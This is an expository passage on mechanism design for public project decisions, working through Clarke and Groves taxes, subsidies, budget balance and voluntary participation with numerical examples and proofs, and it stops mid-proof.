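# Taxes without subsidies in public project decisions: strategy-proofness, budget balance and voluntary participation

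## The decision problem and the requirements on a tax rule

A public project, such as a bridge, a subway line or a bench in a shared garden, is something that a group either builds for all its members or does not build at all. It is worth building when the members' benefits add up to at least the cost. But only the members know their benefits, and each usually has a reason to misreport them. Mechanism design is the branch of economics that starts from a desired outcome and studies which rules would produce it. Here, the question is whether a group can tax its members so that each does best by reporting honestly.

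Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves independently showed in the early 1970s that a tax can remove people's reason to misreport how much they value a public project. Tideman and Tullock (1976), in *A New and Superior Process for Making Social Choices*, set out to explain Clarke's version to other economists and called the tax "bizarre". No one receives money under this tax, and the group must waste the revenue or give it to outsiders, because members who expected some of it back would again have a reason to misreport.

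### Why asking is not enough

Ann, Bob and Carol are considering a project that costs 300. Ann would pay at most 180 for it, Bob 90 and Carol 60. These amounts total 330, so building the project would make the group better off by 30. Each person knows only their own figure.

Suppose outsiders pay for the project and the three report what it is worth to them. They all want it and a higher report can only help, so each has reason to exaggerate. Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, show this with a simple rule: add up the reports, build if the sum is positive, and charge nobody. A supporter who sees the sum falling short does better by reporting a number high enough to get the project built. An opponent has the same reason to exaggerate downwards.

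Suppose each person pays whatever they report, and the project goes ahead if the reports total at least 300. If all three are honest, the project goes ahead, but each pays as much as it is worth to them. If the others were honest, Ann could report 150 and still have the project, keeping 30 for herself. Bob could do the same by reporting 60, or Carol by reporting 30. But if all three underreport like this, the total is 240 and a worthwhile project does not go ahead. This is the free-rider problem, in which each person would rather enjoy the project at the others' expense. The economist Paul Samuelson wrote in 1954 that "it is in the selfish interest of each person to give false signals".

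If each agent's share of the cost is fixed, a report can't raise what its author pays, but agents may still misreport to influence whether the project is built. *The Need for Information* (2023), a set of University of Chicago lecture slides, gives an example in which two agents split a cost of $100,000 evenly and build if their reports total more than that. An agent who values the project above the $50,000 share reports the maximum of $100,000, and one who values it below the share reports zero. The reports therefore act as votes, and either agent can veto the project. If the agents value the project at $70,000 and $45,000, their reports total exactly $100,000, so it is not built and a net gain of $15,000 is lost.

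The same person can first overstate and then understate how much they value a public good. Richard Carson, Groves and Mark Machina give an example in a paper for the Environmental Law Institute's *Stated Preference* (2000), the proceedings of a workshop on surveys. A charity asks people whether they would contribute to a new public good. Saying yes encourages the charity to start the appeal, so people who want the good pledge freely. Once the appeal is running, they do best to give little or nothing and hope that others give enough. In their account, the power to compel payment removes the temptation to do this, because saying yes then makes people more likely to have to pay as well as more likely to get the project.

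It is less clear how far people act on these temptations. In Stockholm in 1969, Peter Bohm asked residents to write down the most they would pay to watch an unreleased television comedy, which would run only if the stated amounts covered a cost of 500 kronor. *Public Goods* (Ledyard 1993), a survey of such experiments, reports that the stated amounts averaged 7.61 kronor among people who were to pay what they stated, 7.73 among those facing a flat fee of 5 kronor, and 8.78 among those paying nothing. The averages follow the order theory predicts, but the gaps are small, and Bohm found no significant difference between any two of the four groups that faced a possible charge. *Estimating the demand for public goods* (Bohm 1972) concluded that economists may have exaggerated the risk of misreporting.

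Ledyard was not persuaded by Bohm's experiment, because the groups had only 23 to 39 members, Bohm could not observe what the programme was worth to them, and most of the instructions argued openly against strategic answers. In simpler experiments with voluntary giving, Ledyard expects contributions of about 40% to 60% of what would be best for the group, which is well above what pure selfishness predicts but well below what the project needs. It is safer for a designer to remove the reason to lie than to rely on people's goodwill.

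### Values, money and mechanisms

The standard model assumes that values are private and that utility is linear in money. Private values means that each person knows only their own value, and that learning another person's value would not change it. Linear utility means that a person with value vᵢ who pays pᵢ has utility vᵢ − pᵢ if the project goes ahead and −pᵢ if it does not.

Linearity is the more doubtful of the two. Tideman and Tullock imagine a voter who would pay $22 to have option B instead of C, and $32 to have A instead of B. The model then implies that the voter would pay $54 to have A instead of C. But the voter might offer only $50, because having already paid $22 would leave them poorer and more careful with money. This hardly matters for a garden bench, but it does for a project that costs people a large part of their savings.

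A mechanism is a rule that turns the members' reports into a decision and a payment for each member. Let d be 1 if the group builds and 0 if it does not. Person i's share of the cost is cᵢ, here 100 for each person. Person i's net value is wᵢ = vᵢ − cᵢ, which is +80 for Ann, −10 for Bob and −40 for Carol, a total gain of 30. Let r be the list of all reported net values, r₋ᵢ the same list without person i's report, and tᵢ the tax that person i pays on top of the share. A negative tᵢ is a subsidy.

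### The requirements

*Undominated Groves Mechanisms* (Guo, Markakis and colleagues, 2012) gives one-line formulas for the first five requirements in the table. The last two requirements concern people who would rather not participate.

| Requirement | Meaning | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient decision | Build exactly when the net values add up to zero or more | d = 1 exactly when Σwᵢ ≥ 0 |
| Strategy-proof | Truth is each person's best report, whatever the others report | wᵢ·d(wᵢ, r₋ᵢ) − tᵢ(wᵢ, r₋ᵢ) ≥ wᵢ·d(x, r₋ᵢ) − tᵢ(x, r₋ᵢ) for every false report x and every r₋ᵢ |
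| Pay-only | No person ever receives money | tᵢ(r) ≥ 0 for every person and every r |
| No deficit | The payments never require money from outside | Σtᵢ(r) ≥ 0 for every r |
| Budget balance | The payments equal the spending exactly, in every case | Σtᵢ(r) = 0 for every r |
| Individual rationality | Nobody ends up worse off than with no project and no payment | wᵢ·d(r) − tᵢ(r) ≥ 0 |
| Universal participation | Nobody gains by abstaining and letting the others decide | wᵢ·d(r) − tᵢ(r) ≥ wᵢ·d(r₋ᵢ) |

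Economists also call a strategy-proof rule "dominant-strategy incentive compatible". The requirements must hold for every r, so a single set of reports is enough to prove that a rule breaks a requirement, but not that it meets one.

Honest reports are easy to get on their own, but hard to get together with the efficient decision. Under majority rule with equal shares and no taxes, nobody gains by misreporting, nobody receives money and the budget balances. But Bob and Carol outvote Ann, and the group loses 30 compared with the efficient decision.

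Efficiency measures benefit in money, which the rich can offer more easily. Osborne and Rubinstein describe a project that two wealthy people value at 100 each and that badly hurts 99 poor people, who could pay only 1 each to stop it. The efficient decision is to build, because 200 exceeds 99.

In the running example, the efficient decision violates individual rationality even before anyone pays a tax, because with equal shares Bob loses 10 and Carol loses 40. Universal participation allows those losses. If Carol had abstained, Ann and Bob would still have built the project, since their net values add up to 70, and Carol would have lost the same 40. Tideman and Tullock describe the right that such a rule gives each voter as "entitlement to the consequence of one's abstention". This right gives people hurt by the project weaker protection than individual rationality does, but it can be stricter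 for a supporter, because it allows no tax on her if the others would have built without her.

A Groves mechanism selects the efficient decision and sets tᵢ = hᵢ(r₋ᵢ) − d·Σrⱼ, where the sum runs over everyone except person i and hᵢ is any function of the others' reports. Clarke's version, the pivotal mechanism, charges a person only when that person's report changes the decision, and the charge equals the loss this causes the others. The surplus, Σtᵢ, is the money a mechanism collects beyond what the group spends on the project. A rebate is money returned to a person in an amount that does not depend on that person's own report.

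### Two ways of keeping the accounts

Writers on this subject use two accounting conventions, often without saying which. The same rule can then appear to waste money under one convention and run short of it under the other.

In tax-on-top accounts, everyone must pay a share of the cost, and any tax is added to that share. Guo and colleagues use this setup, with equal shares for each of n people. The shares already cover the cost, so a pay-only tax cannot leave a deficit, but it can collect too much. In the running example, Ann pays a Clarke tax of 50, so the group pays 350 in total for a project that costs 300.

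In whole-payment accounts, no one has a prior share of the cost, so people's payments must fund the whole project. Kuzmics and Steg (2016) use this accounting in *On public good provision mechanisms with dominant strategies and balanced budget*. Anyone may refuse to take part and get zero, and payments must at least cover the cost whenever the group builds. Kuzmics and Steg's terms can mislead, because "budget balanced" means only that a rule avoids a deficit, and "exact" means that payments equal the cost.

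The whole payment is the share plus the tax, pᵢ = cᵢ·d + tᵢ. If C is the cost, no deficit becomes Σpᵢ ≥ C·d, budget balance becomes Σpᵢ = C·d, and individual rationality becomes vᵢ·d − pᵢ ≥ 0. Pay-only is the only condition whose meaning depends on the kind of account. In tax-on-top accounts it means that nobody pays less than their share of the cost, while in whole-payment accounts it means only that nobody's payment is negative.

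*On the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods* (Green and Laffont 1977) describes a scheme in which, if the project goes ahead, each person receives a subsidy equal to the sum of the others' net values, or pays a tax if that sum is negative. For Ann, the others' net values add up to −50, so she pays 50. Bob receives 40 and Carol receives 70.

| | Ann | Bob | Carol | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
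| Cost share | 100 | 100 | 100 | 300 |
| Tax on top (minus = subsidy) | +50 | −40 | −70 | −60 |
| Whole payment | 150 | 60 | 30 | 240 |
| Value minus whole payment | 30 | 30 | 30 | 90 |

In a footnote, Green and Laffont give another way to handle the cost, which is to leave the values as they are and add the government as an artificial player who values the project at minus its cost. The values of the players other than Ann then total 90 + 60 − 300 = −150, so she pays 150. This gives her whole payment in the table directly.

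The whole payments are therefore 150, 60 and 30. Everyone pays, so the rule passes a pay-only test in these accounts, and everyone is better off than without the project. However, the payments fall 60 short of the cost. In tax-on-top accounts, the same payments fail the test because Bob and Carol receive subsidies.

When each person paid what they stated, Ann, Bob and Carol could have trimmed their reports to these same amounts. Each amount is the lowest value the person could have reported, given the other two reports, with the project still going ahead. Charging people these amounts whatever they report leaves them nothing to gain from trimming, but it also means that the payments don't cover the project's cost. Kuzmics and Steg call this rule the "pivot mechanism", a name easily confused with that of Clarke's tax, which collects 50 too much in the same example.

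*The Need for Information* also finds a deficit in its two-agent example. The agent with the $70,000 value pays $55,000 in all and the other pays $30,000, which leaves the project $15,000 short. Spiegel's lecture notes, *Clarke-Groves mechanisms for optimal provision of public goods*, use the same rule, charging each of two people the full cost minus the other's reported benefit. With honest reports, the rule cannot produce a surplus, although Spiegel allows for one as well as a deficit. The two payments add up to twice the cost minus the joint benefit, which exceeds the cost only when the project is not worth building.

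### The order of the checks

A designer can take the requirements in an order where each answer settles what to look for next.

1. Find out whether the group can compel its members to pay a share. If it can, use tax-on-top accounts and watch for a surplus. If anyone may refuse, use whole-payment accounts and watch for a deficit.
2. Set each person's tax so that truth is the best report whatever the others say.
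3. Search for a set of reports at which someone's tax turns negative. One is enough to show that the rule pays subsidies.
4. Add up the taxes for every possible set of reports. No efficient and strategy-proof rule for this problem makes the sum zero every time, so find out in which direction it misses.
5. If it leaves a surplus, estimate how large that is likely to be, and work out how much can go back as rebates.
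6. Compare each person's final position with having no project, and then with staying at home while the others decide.
7. If the requirements still collide, choose which one to relax. The group might settle for reports that are honest only on average, accept some wrong decisions, or find outside money.
8. Try the result on people who may misunderstand the rule, collude or run out of cash.

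## Setting the tax so that truth is the best answer

A group can work out Clarke's tax, the pivotal mechanism, by hand:

1. Add up the reported net values, and build if the total is zero or more.
2. Leave out one person's report and add up the others.
3. If the decision stays the same, that person pays no tax.
4. If the decision flips, that person is "pivotal" and pays what the flip costs the others. This is the others' total with any minus sign dropped.
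5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for everyone else.

Ann, Bob and Carol report net values of +80, −10 and −40. The total is 30, so they build.

| Person left out | Others' total | Decision without them | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | −50 | Do not build | 50 |
| Bob | +40 | Build | 0 |
| Carol | +70 | Build | 0 |

Only Ann changes the decision. Bob and Carol lose 50 between them because she took part, so she pays 50 on top of her share of 100. She still ends up 30 better off than if the group had not built.

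### What a lie would cost

Carol loses 40 from the project and could block it by reporting −71, which brings the total to −1. But she would then be pivotal and pay a tax of 70, the sum of Ann's and Bob's net values, to avoid a loss of 40. Bob could block the project by reporting −41, but he would pay 40 to avoid a loss of 10.

Ann can't reduce her tax by reporting less. Her report affects whether she owes the tax, but the amount depends only on what Bob and Carol report. If she reports 50 or more, she pays 50. If she reports less than 50, she pays nothing, but she loses a project that would have left her 30 ahead.

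As Tideman and Tullock describe the rule, each voter can either accept the outcome that would occur without them or change it by paying the net loss that the others report. Ann would pay 50 for a change worth 80 to her, Bob 40 for one worth 10 to him, and Carol 70 for one worth 40 to her, so only Ann gains by changing the outcome. A voter who reports honestly gets the change exactly when it is worth the price to them.

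Some lies leave the liar no worse off. If Carol reports −60, the group still builds and she still pays no tax. But she gains nothing and takes a risk. If Ann's net value had been 65 instead of 80, the same lie would have blocked the project, and Carol would have paid 55 to avoid a loss of 40. Strategy-proofness guarantees only that lying never leaves the liar better off than telling the truth, so the lie can still harm other people. When Carol reports −60, Ann's tax rises from 50 to 70.

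More than one person can be pivotal at once. In Tideman and Tullock's example, two voters would pay $30 and $40 to have option A, and a third would pay $60 to have option B. A wins by $70 to $60, but it would lose if either of its supporters were absent. The first voter therefore pays a tax of $20 and the second a tax of $30.

The method also works with more than two options. Each voter puts a money value on every option, and the group chooses the option with the highest total. Each voter then pays the difference between the most the others could have had without that voter and what they get from the chosen option. Tideman and Tullock give this example, in dollars:

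| Voter | A | B | C | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 20 | 0 | 30 |
| 2 | 0 | 60 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 40 | 0 | 50 | 30 |
| Total | 90 | 80 | 70 | 60 |

A has the highest total. Without voter 1, the others would have chosen C, which is worth 70 to them, while A is worth 40, so voter 1 pays the difference of 30. Majority voting gives no clear winner here, because A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Adding up money values can produce a tie but never such a cycle.

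### The Groves family and why it works

Every tax in the Groves family, Clarke's included, makes honesty the best policy. If S stands for the total of the others' reported net values, the formula for person i's tax is

tᵢ = hᵢ − d·S,

where hᵢ can be any amount that depends only on the others' reports. The proof that truth is a dominant strategy takes four steps:

1. Person i's utility is wᵢ·d − tᵢ, which equals (wᵢ + S)·d − hᵢ.
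2. The others' reports fix both S and hᵢ, so person i's report matters only through the decision d.
3. Person i therefore wants the group to build if wᵢ + S is positive and not to build if it is negative. If it is zero, person i doesn't mind.
4. The group builds exactly when person i's report plus S is zero or more. If person i reports wᵢ, the group makes the decision that person i wants.

The proof holds whether or not the others are honest, because S is the total of whatever they report. It also doesn't depend on hᵢ. It does require utility to be linear in money, so that a tax of 50 always cancels a benefit of 50.

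hᵢ doesn't affect the incentive to be honest, but it determines who pays and how much. In Clarke's tax, hᵢ is S if S is positive and zero otherwise, which is what the others would get if they decided without person i. For Carol, S is 70, so hᵢ is 70 and her tax is 70 − 70 = 0. For Ann, S is −50, so hᵢ is 0 and her tax is 0 + 50 = 50.

Setting hᵢ to zero for everyone gives Green and Laffont's subsidy scheme, which paid out 60 more than it collected. By step 1 of the proof, each person's utility then equals the whole group's gain of 30, so everyone wants the efficient decision. But the project produces this gain only once and three people each receive it, so outsiders have to supply the other 60. With n people, the deficit is always n − 1 times the gain from the project.

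Charging each person a fixed 20 would recover that 60. But if Carol's net value were −20, the gain would be 50 and the payout 100, so the same charges would leave the scheme 40 short. If the group decided not to build, all three would pay 20 and get nothing.

### Where the idea came from

Tideman and Plassmann (2016), in *Efficient Collective Decision-Making, Marginal Cost Pricing, and Quadratic Voting*, write that Samuelson's 1954 paper led many economists to think it was pointless to look for an efficient way to provide public goods. The solution grew partly out of work on ordinary markets and large firms.

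Vickrey, in *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* (1961), considered a market with so few buyers and sellers that each can influence the price. A public agency would handle all the trade and ask everyone for their supply or demand schedule. For each unit, the agency would pay a seller the price that would have resulted if that seller had supplied no further units. Sellers would then have no direct reason to misreport, and neither would buyers under a matching rule. But sellers would receive more than the market price on average and buyers would pay less, so the agency would run a deficit. Vickrey doubted that the full scheme could ever be worth carrying out.

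The same paper is better known for the second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. If Ann, Bob and Carol bid 180, 90 and 60 for an object that only one of them can have, Ann wins it and pays 90, which is what it was worth to Bob, who would have won it if she had not bid. As with Clarke's tax, she pays the amount the others lose because she takes part.

Clarke (1971), in *Multipart Pricing of Public Goods*, applied this kind of charge to public goods, apparently without knowing of Vickrey's work. Clarke started with the question of how much of a public good to buy, which is harder than a yes-or-no decision. Suppose Dan and Eve are deciding how long a path to lay. The path costs 12 per metre, and each of them is assigned half of that, or 6. Once the path is q metres long, a further metre is worth 12 − q to Dan and 8 − q to Eve. These values add up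 to the cost of 12 when q is 4, so the efficient length is 4 metres.

If Dan and Eve split the cost evenly, Dan would want 6 metres and Eve would want 2, so both would have a reason to misreport. Spiegel shows that, under an even split, honesty is generally best only if the two people have the same tastes.

Under Clarke's rule, each person pays a fixed charge and a variable charge. Anyone who reports nothing counts as valuing every metre at their assigned share. If Dan reported nothing, the path would be 2 metres long, because his 6 and Eve's 8 − 2 would add up to 12. His fixed charge is his share of 6 for each of those 2 metres, or 12. This charge depends only on his share and Eve's report, so his own report can't change it.

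For each metre beyond 2, Dan pays the cost of that metre minus what Eve reports it is worth to her. This price rises as the path gets longer, because Eve values each further metre less. At 4 metres, the efficient length, the price reaches 8, which is what a further metre is worth to Dan, so he wants to stop there. Extending the path from 2 to 4 metres costs him 14, which brings his total payment to 26. This is 2 more than his 24 share of the cost, and the difference equals Eve's net loss from the longer path.

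Eve pays 26 as well. Without her report the path would be 6 metres long, so her fixed charge is 36. She gets 10 back because her report shortens the path to 4 metres. Together they pay 52 for a path that costs 48. Clarke pointed out that the payments always equal or exceed the cost.

Groves came to the problem from the study of firms and planned economies. *Incentives in Teams* (Groves, 1973) describes a conglomerate whose head allocates a scarce resource among divisions. Only each division's manager knows how well it could use the resource, and a manager who cares only about their own division may gain by sending false information.

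The head could pay managers only for right decisions, but would then have to know which decisions were right. Sharing the firm's total profit needs less information, but managers then also lose pay when others decide badly. Groves instead lets each division keep its own profit and adds the profit that the head expects the other divisions to make, minus a fixed charge. The head doesn't need to know whether the reports are accurate. The other divisions' expected profit corresponds to S in the tax formula, and the fixed charge corresponds to hᵢ.

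Groves presented an early version of *Incentives in Teams* in September 1970, about a year before Clarke's article appeared. Groves's result is weaker than strategy-proofness, because he showed only that honesty is a manager's best strategy when the other managers are honest too. The paper also dealt with private resources inside an organisation, not public goods.

Groves and Loeb (1975), in *Incentives and public inputs*, removed both limits by considering firms that share an input they can all use at once. D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet describe the model in *Incentive Games with Incomplete Information*. Each firm reports how its revenue depends on the amount of the input, and a central agency chooses the amount that maximises total reported profit. The agency then credits each firm with the others' reported revenue and charges it the entire cost of the input, plus a further amount that serves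 as hᵢ. After these payments, a firm's own profit rises and falls with the profit of the whole group.

Holmström (1979), in *Groves' Scheme on Restricted Domains*, credits Groves and Loeb with proving that telling the truth is a dominant strategy when people can report their preferences in full. He adds that Clarke had already proved this for preferences that vary in only one respect. According to Tideman and Plassmann, Groves and Loeb did not know of Clarke's work when they proposed the same mechanism.

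### Why no other tax will do

Vickrey had looked for a cheaper version of the marketing scheme, but every change that reduced the deficit seemed either to require outside information about the right price or to give people a direct reason to misreport again. In *Characterization of Satisfactory Mechanisms for the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods* (1977), Green and Laffont proved more generally that, for public decisions, every strategy-proof rule that always takes the efficient decision is a Groves mechanism. A designer who insists on both requirements can therefore choose only hᵢ.

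Ann's case illustrates the two-step proof for a yes-or-no project. Bob and Carol report −10 and −40, so an efficient rule must build if Ann reports 50 or more and must not build if she reports less.

Truth can be Ann's best answer only if all her reports that lead to the same decision carry the same tax. The group builds whether she reports 60 or 80. If she paid less after reporting 60, she would report 60 even if the truth were 80. Ann therefore faces one tax if the group builds and another if it doesn't.

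Second, the difference between these two taxes must be exactly 50 to remove Ann's incentive to misreport her value. If the difference were 45 and her net value were 47, she would claim 50 and come out 2 ahead, and the group would build a project with a total net value of −3. If the difference were 55 and her net value were 52, she would report less than 50, giving up a benefit of 52 to save 55 in tax, and the group would miss a project with a total net value of 2.

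Let h be Ann's tax if the group doesn't build. Her tax if it builds is then h + 50, which is h minus the others' total of −50, as in the Groves formula. By the first step, h can't vary with her own report, but it can vary with Bob's and Carol's because she doesn't control those.

The second step works only if Ann's net value could lie close to 50 on either side. If everyone knew that it was either 20 or 80, any difference between her taxes from 20 to 80 would give her no reason to lie. The group could charge her 20 instead of 50, which would not be a Groves mechanism. Gaps between possible values therefore give the designer some freedom, though very little if the gaps are small. For example, if net values have to be whole numbers, Ann's could be 49 or 50, so the difference between her taxes can be anywhere from 49 to 50.

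Green and Laffont's original proof allowed people to have almost any preferences. Holmström showed that a designer cannot find other taxes by ruling out some preferences in advance if the remaining preferences are "smoothly connected". Preferences are smoothly connected if any valuation a person might have can change gradually into any other, passing only through valuations also possible for that person. Along the way, the value of each decision must change smoothly, and at a limited rate for the decisions that become efficient at some point on the path.

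This condition holds whenever any weighted average of two possible valuations is also possible. For a yes-or-no project, any unbroken range of net values qualifies. So knowing that Ann's net value lies between 40 and 90 gives the designer no new options, because her value could still be slightly above or below 50. For decisions about quantity, the condition also holds when people value each additional unit less than the last. Mark Walker had proved this case separately, and Holmström's theorem includes both it and Green and Laffont's.

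In his proof, Holmström gradually changes a person's true valuation from one possibility to another. In a smooth problem, as a lie gets smaller, the person's loss from the changed decision shrinks much faster than the lie itself. If hᵢ changed with the person's own report, they could tell a small enough lie in the right direction and gain more through hᵢ than they lost through the decision. So hᵢ must stay constant along the path, which means it can depend only on the others' reports.

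Holmström also gives a counterexample in which the smoothness condition fails. It also fails in a simpler case, where Dan and Eve can put a bench anywhere along a path 1 kilometre long. Dan loses 1 for every kilometre between the bench and his favourite spot, and Eve doesn't care where it goes, so the efficient decision is to put it where Dan wants it. In a Groves mechanism, Dan's payment could not vary with his report, because Eve is equally happy with every position.

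But suppose Dan receives a bonus of half the distance between the start of the path and the spot he reports. If he reports a spot 0.1 kilometres too far along, he gains 0.05 from the bonus and loses 0.1 from the misplaced bench. If he reports a spot too near the start, he gets a smaller bonus and a misplaced bench. He therefore stays honest under a tax that is not a Groves mechanism. This works because his loss has a sharp corner at his favourite spot, so even a tiny lie causes a loss in proportion to its size. In Holmström's own example, the second person does care and always prefers a higher position, but the first person's favourite is still the efficient choice.

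This exception cannot arise for a yes-or-no project if a person's net value can be any number within a range. Holmström concludes that "for all practical purposes" making honesty a dominant strategy requires a Groves mechanism. He calls this a negative result because its payments need not add up to zero.

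## Testing a tax rule for subsidies

Clarke's tax makes honest reporting everyone's best choice without ever paying anyone a subsidy. In most settings, no other efficient, strategy-proof rule does this while collecting less tax. But many strategy-proof rules pay subsidies for some reports and not for others, so a designer has to check every possible set of reports.

### The test for a Groves mechanism

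By the Groves formula, tᵢ = hᵢ − d·S, person i's tax is hᵢ if the group doesn't build and hᵢ − S if it does. To be pay-only, the rule must keep the tax at zero or more for every decision that person i can bring about. That gives the test:

hᵢ must be at least as large as the highest total value the others could get from any decision that person i can bring about.

If person i can bring about either decision, the others could get 0 or S, so hᵢ must be at least max(0, S). The table applies the test to Ann, Bob and Carol, whose net values are +80, −10 and −40.

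| | Ann | Bob | Carol | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Others' total, S | −50 | +40 | +70 | |
| Lowest hᵢ that passes | 0 | 40 | 70 | |
| Tax if hᵢ = 0 | 50 | −40 | −70 | −60 |
| Tax if hᵢ = 20 | 70 | −20 | −50 | 0 |
| Tax if hᵢ = 400 | 450 | 360 | 330 | 1,140 |
| Clarke's tax | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 |

The flat charge of 20 that balances the budget here still leaves Bob and Carol with subsidies. If values can range from 0 to 300, two people's net values can total up to 400, so a flat charge must be 400 per person to pass the test in every case. In this example, that would collect 1,140 on top of the project's cost. Clarke's tax passes the test and collects only 50 because its hᵢ rises and falls with S.

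The same test works with more than two options. Clarke's tax passes it because the chosen option can't give the others more than their best option would. *A Primer on Strategic Games* (2011) derives the result in this form. In its notation, money received is positive, so a pay-only rule has tᵢ ≤ 0.

### Why Clarke's tax is the cheapest

Clarke's tax sets hᵢ at max(0, S), so any discount could create a subsidy. Guo and colleagues prove that everyone is at least as well off under this tax as under any other pay-only Groves mechanism, whatever people report.

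To see why, suppose another Groves mechanism charges Ann 45 instead of 50 when Bob and Carol report −10 and −40. The discount of 5 can depend only on Bob's and Carol's reports, so Ann gets it whatever she reports. If she reported a net value of zero, the group wouldn't build and Clarke's tax would charge her nothing. The other mechanism would therefore pay her 5, so it isn't pay-only.

The proof requires that each person can reduce their own Clarke tax to zero. Anyone who can report a value equal to their share of the cost can do this, because a net value of zero never changes the decision. The shares don't have to be equal.

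The result can fail if some people can't report a net value of zero. Suppose everyone knows that Ann's net value is at least 20, and Bob's and Carol's add up to −10. The group will build no matter what Ann reports. Clarke's tax still charges her 10, since Bob and Carol would not have built without her. But because she can't prevent the project, avoiding a subsidy only requires her hᵢ to be at least −10. A designer could set it at −10 and charge her nothing.

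Hashimoto and Shiozawa (2016), in *Strategy-Proof Probabilistic Mechanisms for Public Decision with Money*, cite a 1986 result by Hervé Moulin that Clarke's tax is the only efficient, strategy-proof mechanism that meets a certain lower bound on people's welfare. Moulin allowed any preferences that are linear in money. Nakamura (2019), in *Strategy-proof characterizations of the pivotal mechanisms on restricted domains*, identifies exactly which restrictions on preferences Moulin's strategy-proof results still hold under.

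### Repairing a rule that pays subsidies

A designer can make any strategy-proof rule for a yes-or-no project pay-only, even if its decisions aren't efficient. As in Ann's case, a person's own report can affect their payment only by changing the decision. *Endogenous shareholding auctions* (2026) uses this fact to show that, given what the others report, a person can reach at most two combinations of outcome and payment. This limits the subsidy they can get.

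The repair takes three steps:

1. Hold the others' reports fixed and find person i's payment with the project and without it, leaving out any decision that person i can't bring about.
2. If the lower payment is negative, add a charge of the same size to both payments.
3. Repeat this for every person and for all possible reports by the others.

The charge depends only on the others' reports, so honesty remains person i's best choice.

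Green and Laffont's subsidy scheme sets hᵢ to zero. The repair adds a charge of 0 for Ann, 40 for Bob and 70 for Carol, which turns the scheme into Clarke's tax. The charges total 110 and turn a deficit of 60 into a surplus of 50. Under the subsidy scheme, each of the three was 30 better off than without the project. After the repair, Bob is 10 worse off than without the project and Carol is 40 worse off.

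With other kinds of decision, it may be impossible to repair the rule. Suppose the group lets Dan choose the length of a path and pays him 2 for every metre. Dan does best by being honest, but if the path can be any length, the subsidy has no limit, so no charge is sure to cover it.

A similar charge can protect a rule against a deficit. Guo (2026), in *Asymptotically Optimal Public Project Redistribution without Bounded Precision*, designs a mechanism that returns most of Clarke's revenue to the members. Its rebates are based on estimates, so they could exceed the revenue, but Guo proves that the excess can't be more than a known fraction of the total reported value. No one's charge may depend on their own report, which the total includes, so Guo covers the possible excess by charging each person a fraction of the others' total.

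Suppose the deficit could be at most 10% of the total value that Ann, Bob and Carol report. They report 180, 90 and 60, so the limit is 33. Charging each person 5% of what the other two report takes 7.50 from Ann, 12 from Bob and 13.50 from Carol, for a total of 33. A 5% rate is enough because each report counts towards two people's charges.

Such a charge doubles the mechanism's maximum waste, because the estimates might have been too low instead of too high. It also guarantees only that the total isn't negative. Individual members may still receive money, because Guo doesn't require the mechanism to be pay-only.

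### Payments under any yes-or-no rule

In whole-payment accounts, where people's payments have to fund the entire project, Kuzmics and Steg give a formula for every strategy-proof yes-or-no rule. Let kᵢ be the lowest value that person i could report with the group still building, given the others' reports. A rule is strategy-proof exactly when raising a report never stops the project and person i's whole payment is

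pᵢ = kᵢ·d − uᵢ,

where uᵢ depends only on the others' reports. If person i can make the group build or not build, the payments for the two decisions must differ by kᵢ, just as Ann's two taxes had to differ by 50. The term uᵢ is the utility that person i would have with the lowest possible value.

Clarke's tax fits the formula once each person's share of 100 is added back:

| | Ann | Bob | Carol |
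|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest report that secures the project, kᵢ | 150 | 60 | 30 |
| Whole payment, pᵢ | 150 | 100 | 100 |
| Term set by the others, uᵢ = kᵢ − pᵢ | 0 | −40 | −70 |

Bob's uᵢ is −40 because, if the project were worth nothing to him, his honest report would block it and he would pay a tax of 40 for doing so.

A strategy-proof rule is individually rational exactly when uᵢ is never negative. Checking a person with the lowest possible value is enough, because anyone with a higher value could submit the same report and do at least as well.

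Suppose the lowest possible value is zero. Pay-only and individual rationality then leave just one payment rule for any given decision rule:

1. If the group would not build when person i reports zero, person i would then pay −uᵢ. A pay-only rule can't let this be negative, so uᵢ can't be above zero.
2. If the group would build even when person i reports zero, then kᵢ is zero and person i again pays −uᵢ. So uᵢ can't be above zero here either.
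3. Individual rationality says that uᵢ can't be below zero, so it must be exactly zero.

Each person therefore pays kᵢ if the group builds and nothing if it doesn't. For the efficient decision, these are the same payments that left the project 60 short, and the designer can't adjust any other term to raise the missing money.

The shortfall can be much larger under other decision rules. Suppose the group builds whenever at least two of the three report 100 or more, and all three report 120. The group would still have built if any one of them had reported zero, so each kᵢ is zero and nobody pays anything. Ordinary majority voting with equal shares avoids this by charging everyone 100 regardless, but uᵢ is then −100 for each of them, which violates individual rationality.

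If the lowest possible value is above zero, the designer can charge a person whose report can't stop the project any amount up to that value. If everyone's value is at least 20, for example, the tax can be anything from 0 to 20. If values can be negative, the ban on subsidies can conflict with voluntary participation, because a person harmed by a project they can't stop has to receive compensation.

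### When every rebate must be zero

In tax-on-top accounts, a similar argument applies to a person with a net value of zero, who doesn't care whether the group builds. A pay-only rule can't pay them, and under universal participation it can't charge them, because they would rather abstain than pay. Their tax is therefore zero, and strategy-proofness determines the tax for every other report.

Drexl and Kleiner (2018), in *Why Voting?*, reach the same conclusion without requiring the rule to be pay-only. They require only that there is no deficit, so some people could receive money if others paid enough to cover it. But they add the assumption that the decision rule is anonymous, meaning that swapping two people's reports never changes the decision.

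Each person's tax can be split into an incentive payment and a rebate. A negative rebate is an extra charge. A person makes an incentive payment only if they are pivotal, meaning the decision would have been different if they had reported zero. Under the efficient decision rule, the incentive payment is Clarke's tax.

Their lemma states that a strategy-proof rule with an anonymous decision satisfies universal participation and never leaves a deficit exactly when every rebate is zero. The proof that the rebates must be zero goes as follows:

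1. A person who reports zero makes no incentive payment, so their tax consists only of the rebate. If the rebate were negative, a person with a net value of zero would gain by abstaining. No rebate can therefore be negative.
2. Take any reports by the others, and suppose the group builds when person i reports zero. Nobody with a negative report is pivotal, because changing that report to zero can only strengthen the case for building. If nobody with a positive report is pivotal either, go straight to step 5.
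3. Otherwise, let person i copy the highest report among the others. The group still builds, and it would also build if person i went back to zero. By anonymity, it would build if the person whose report was copied switched to zero instead, because this only swaps two names. If someone with a lower report switched to zero, the reports left would be at least as favourable. So nobody is pivotal.
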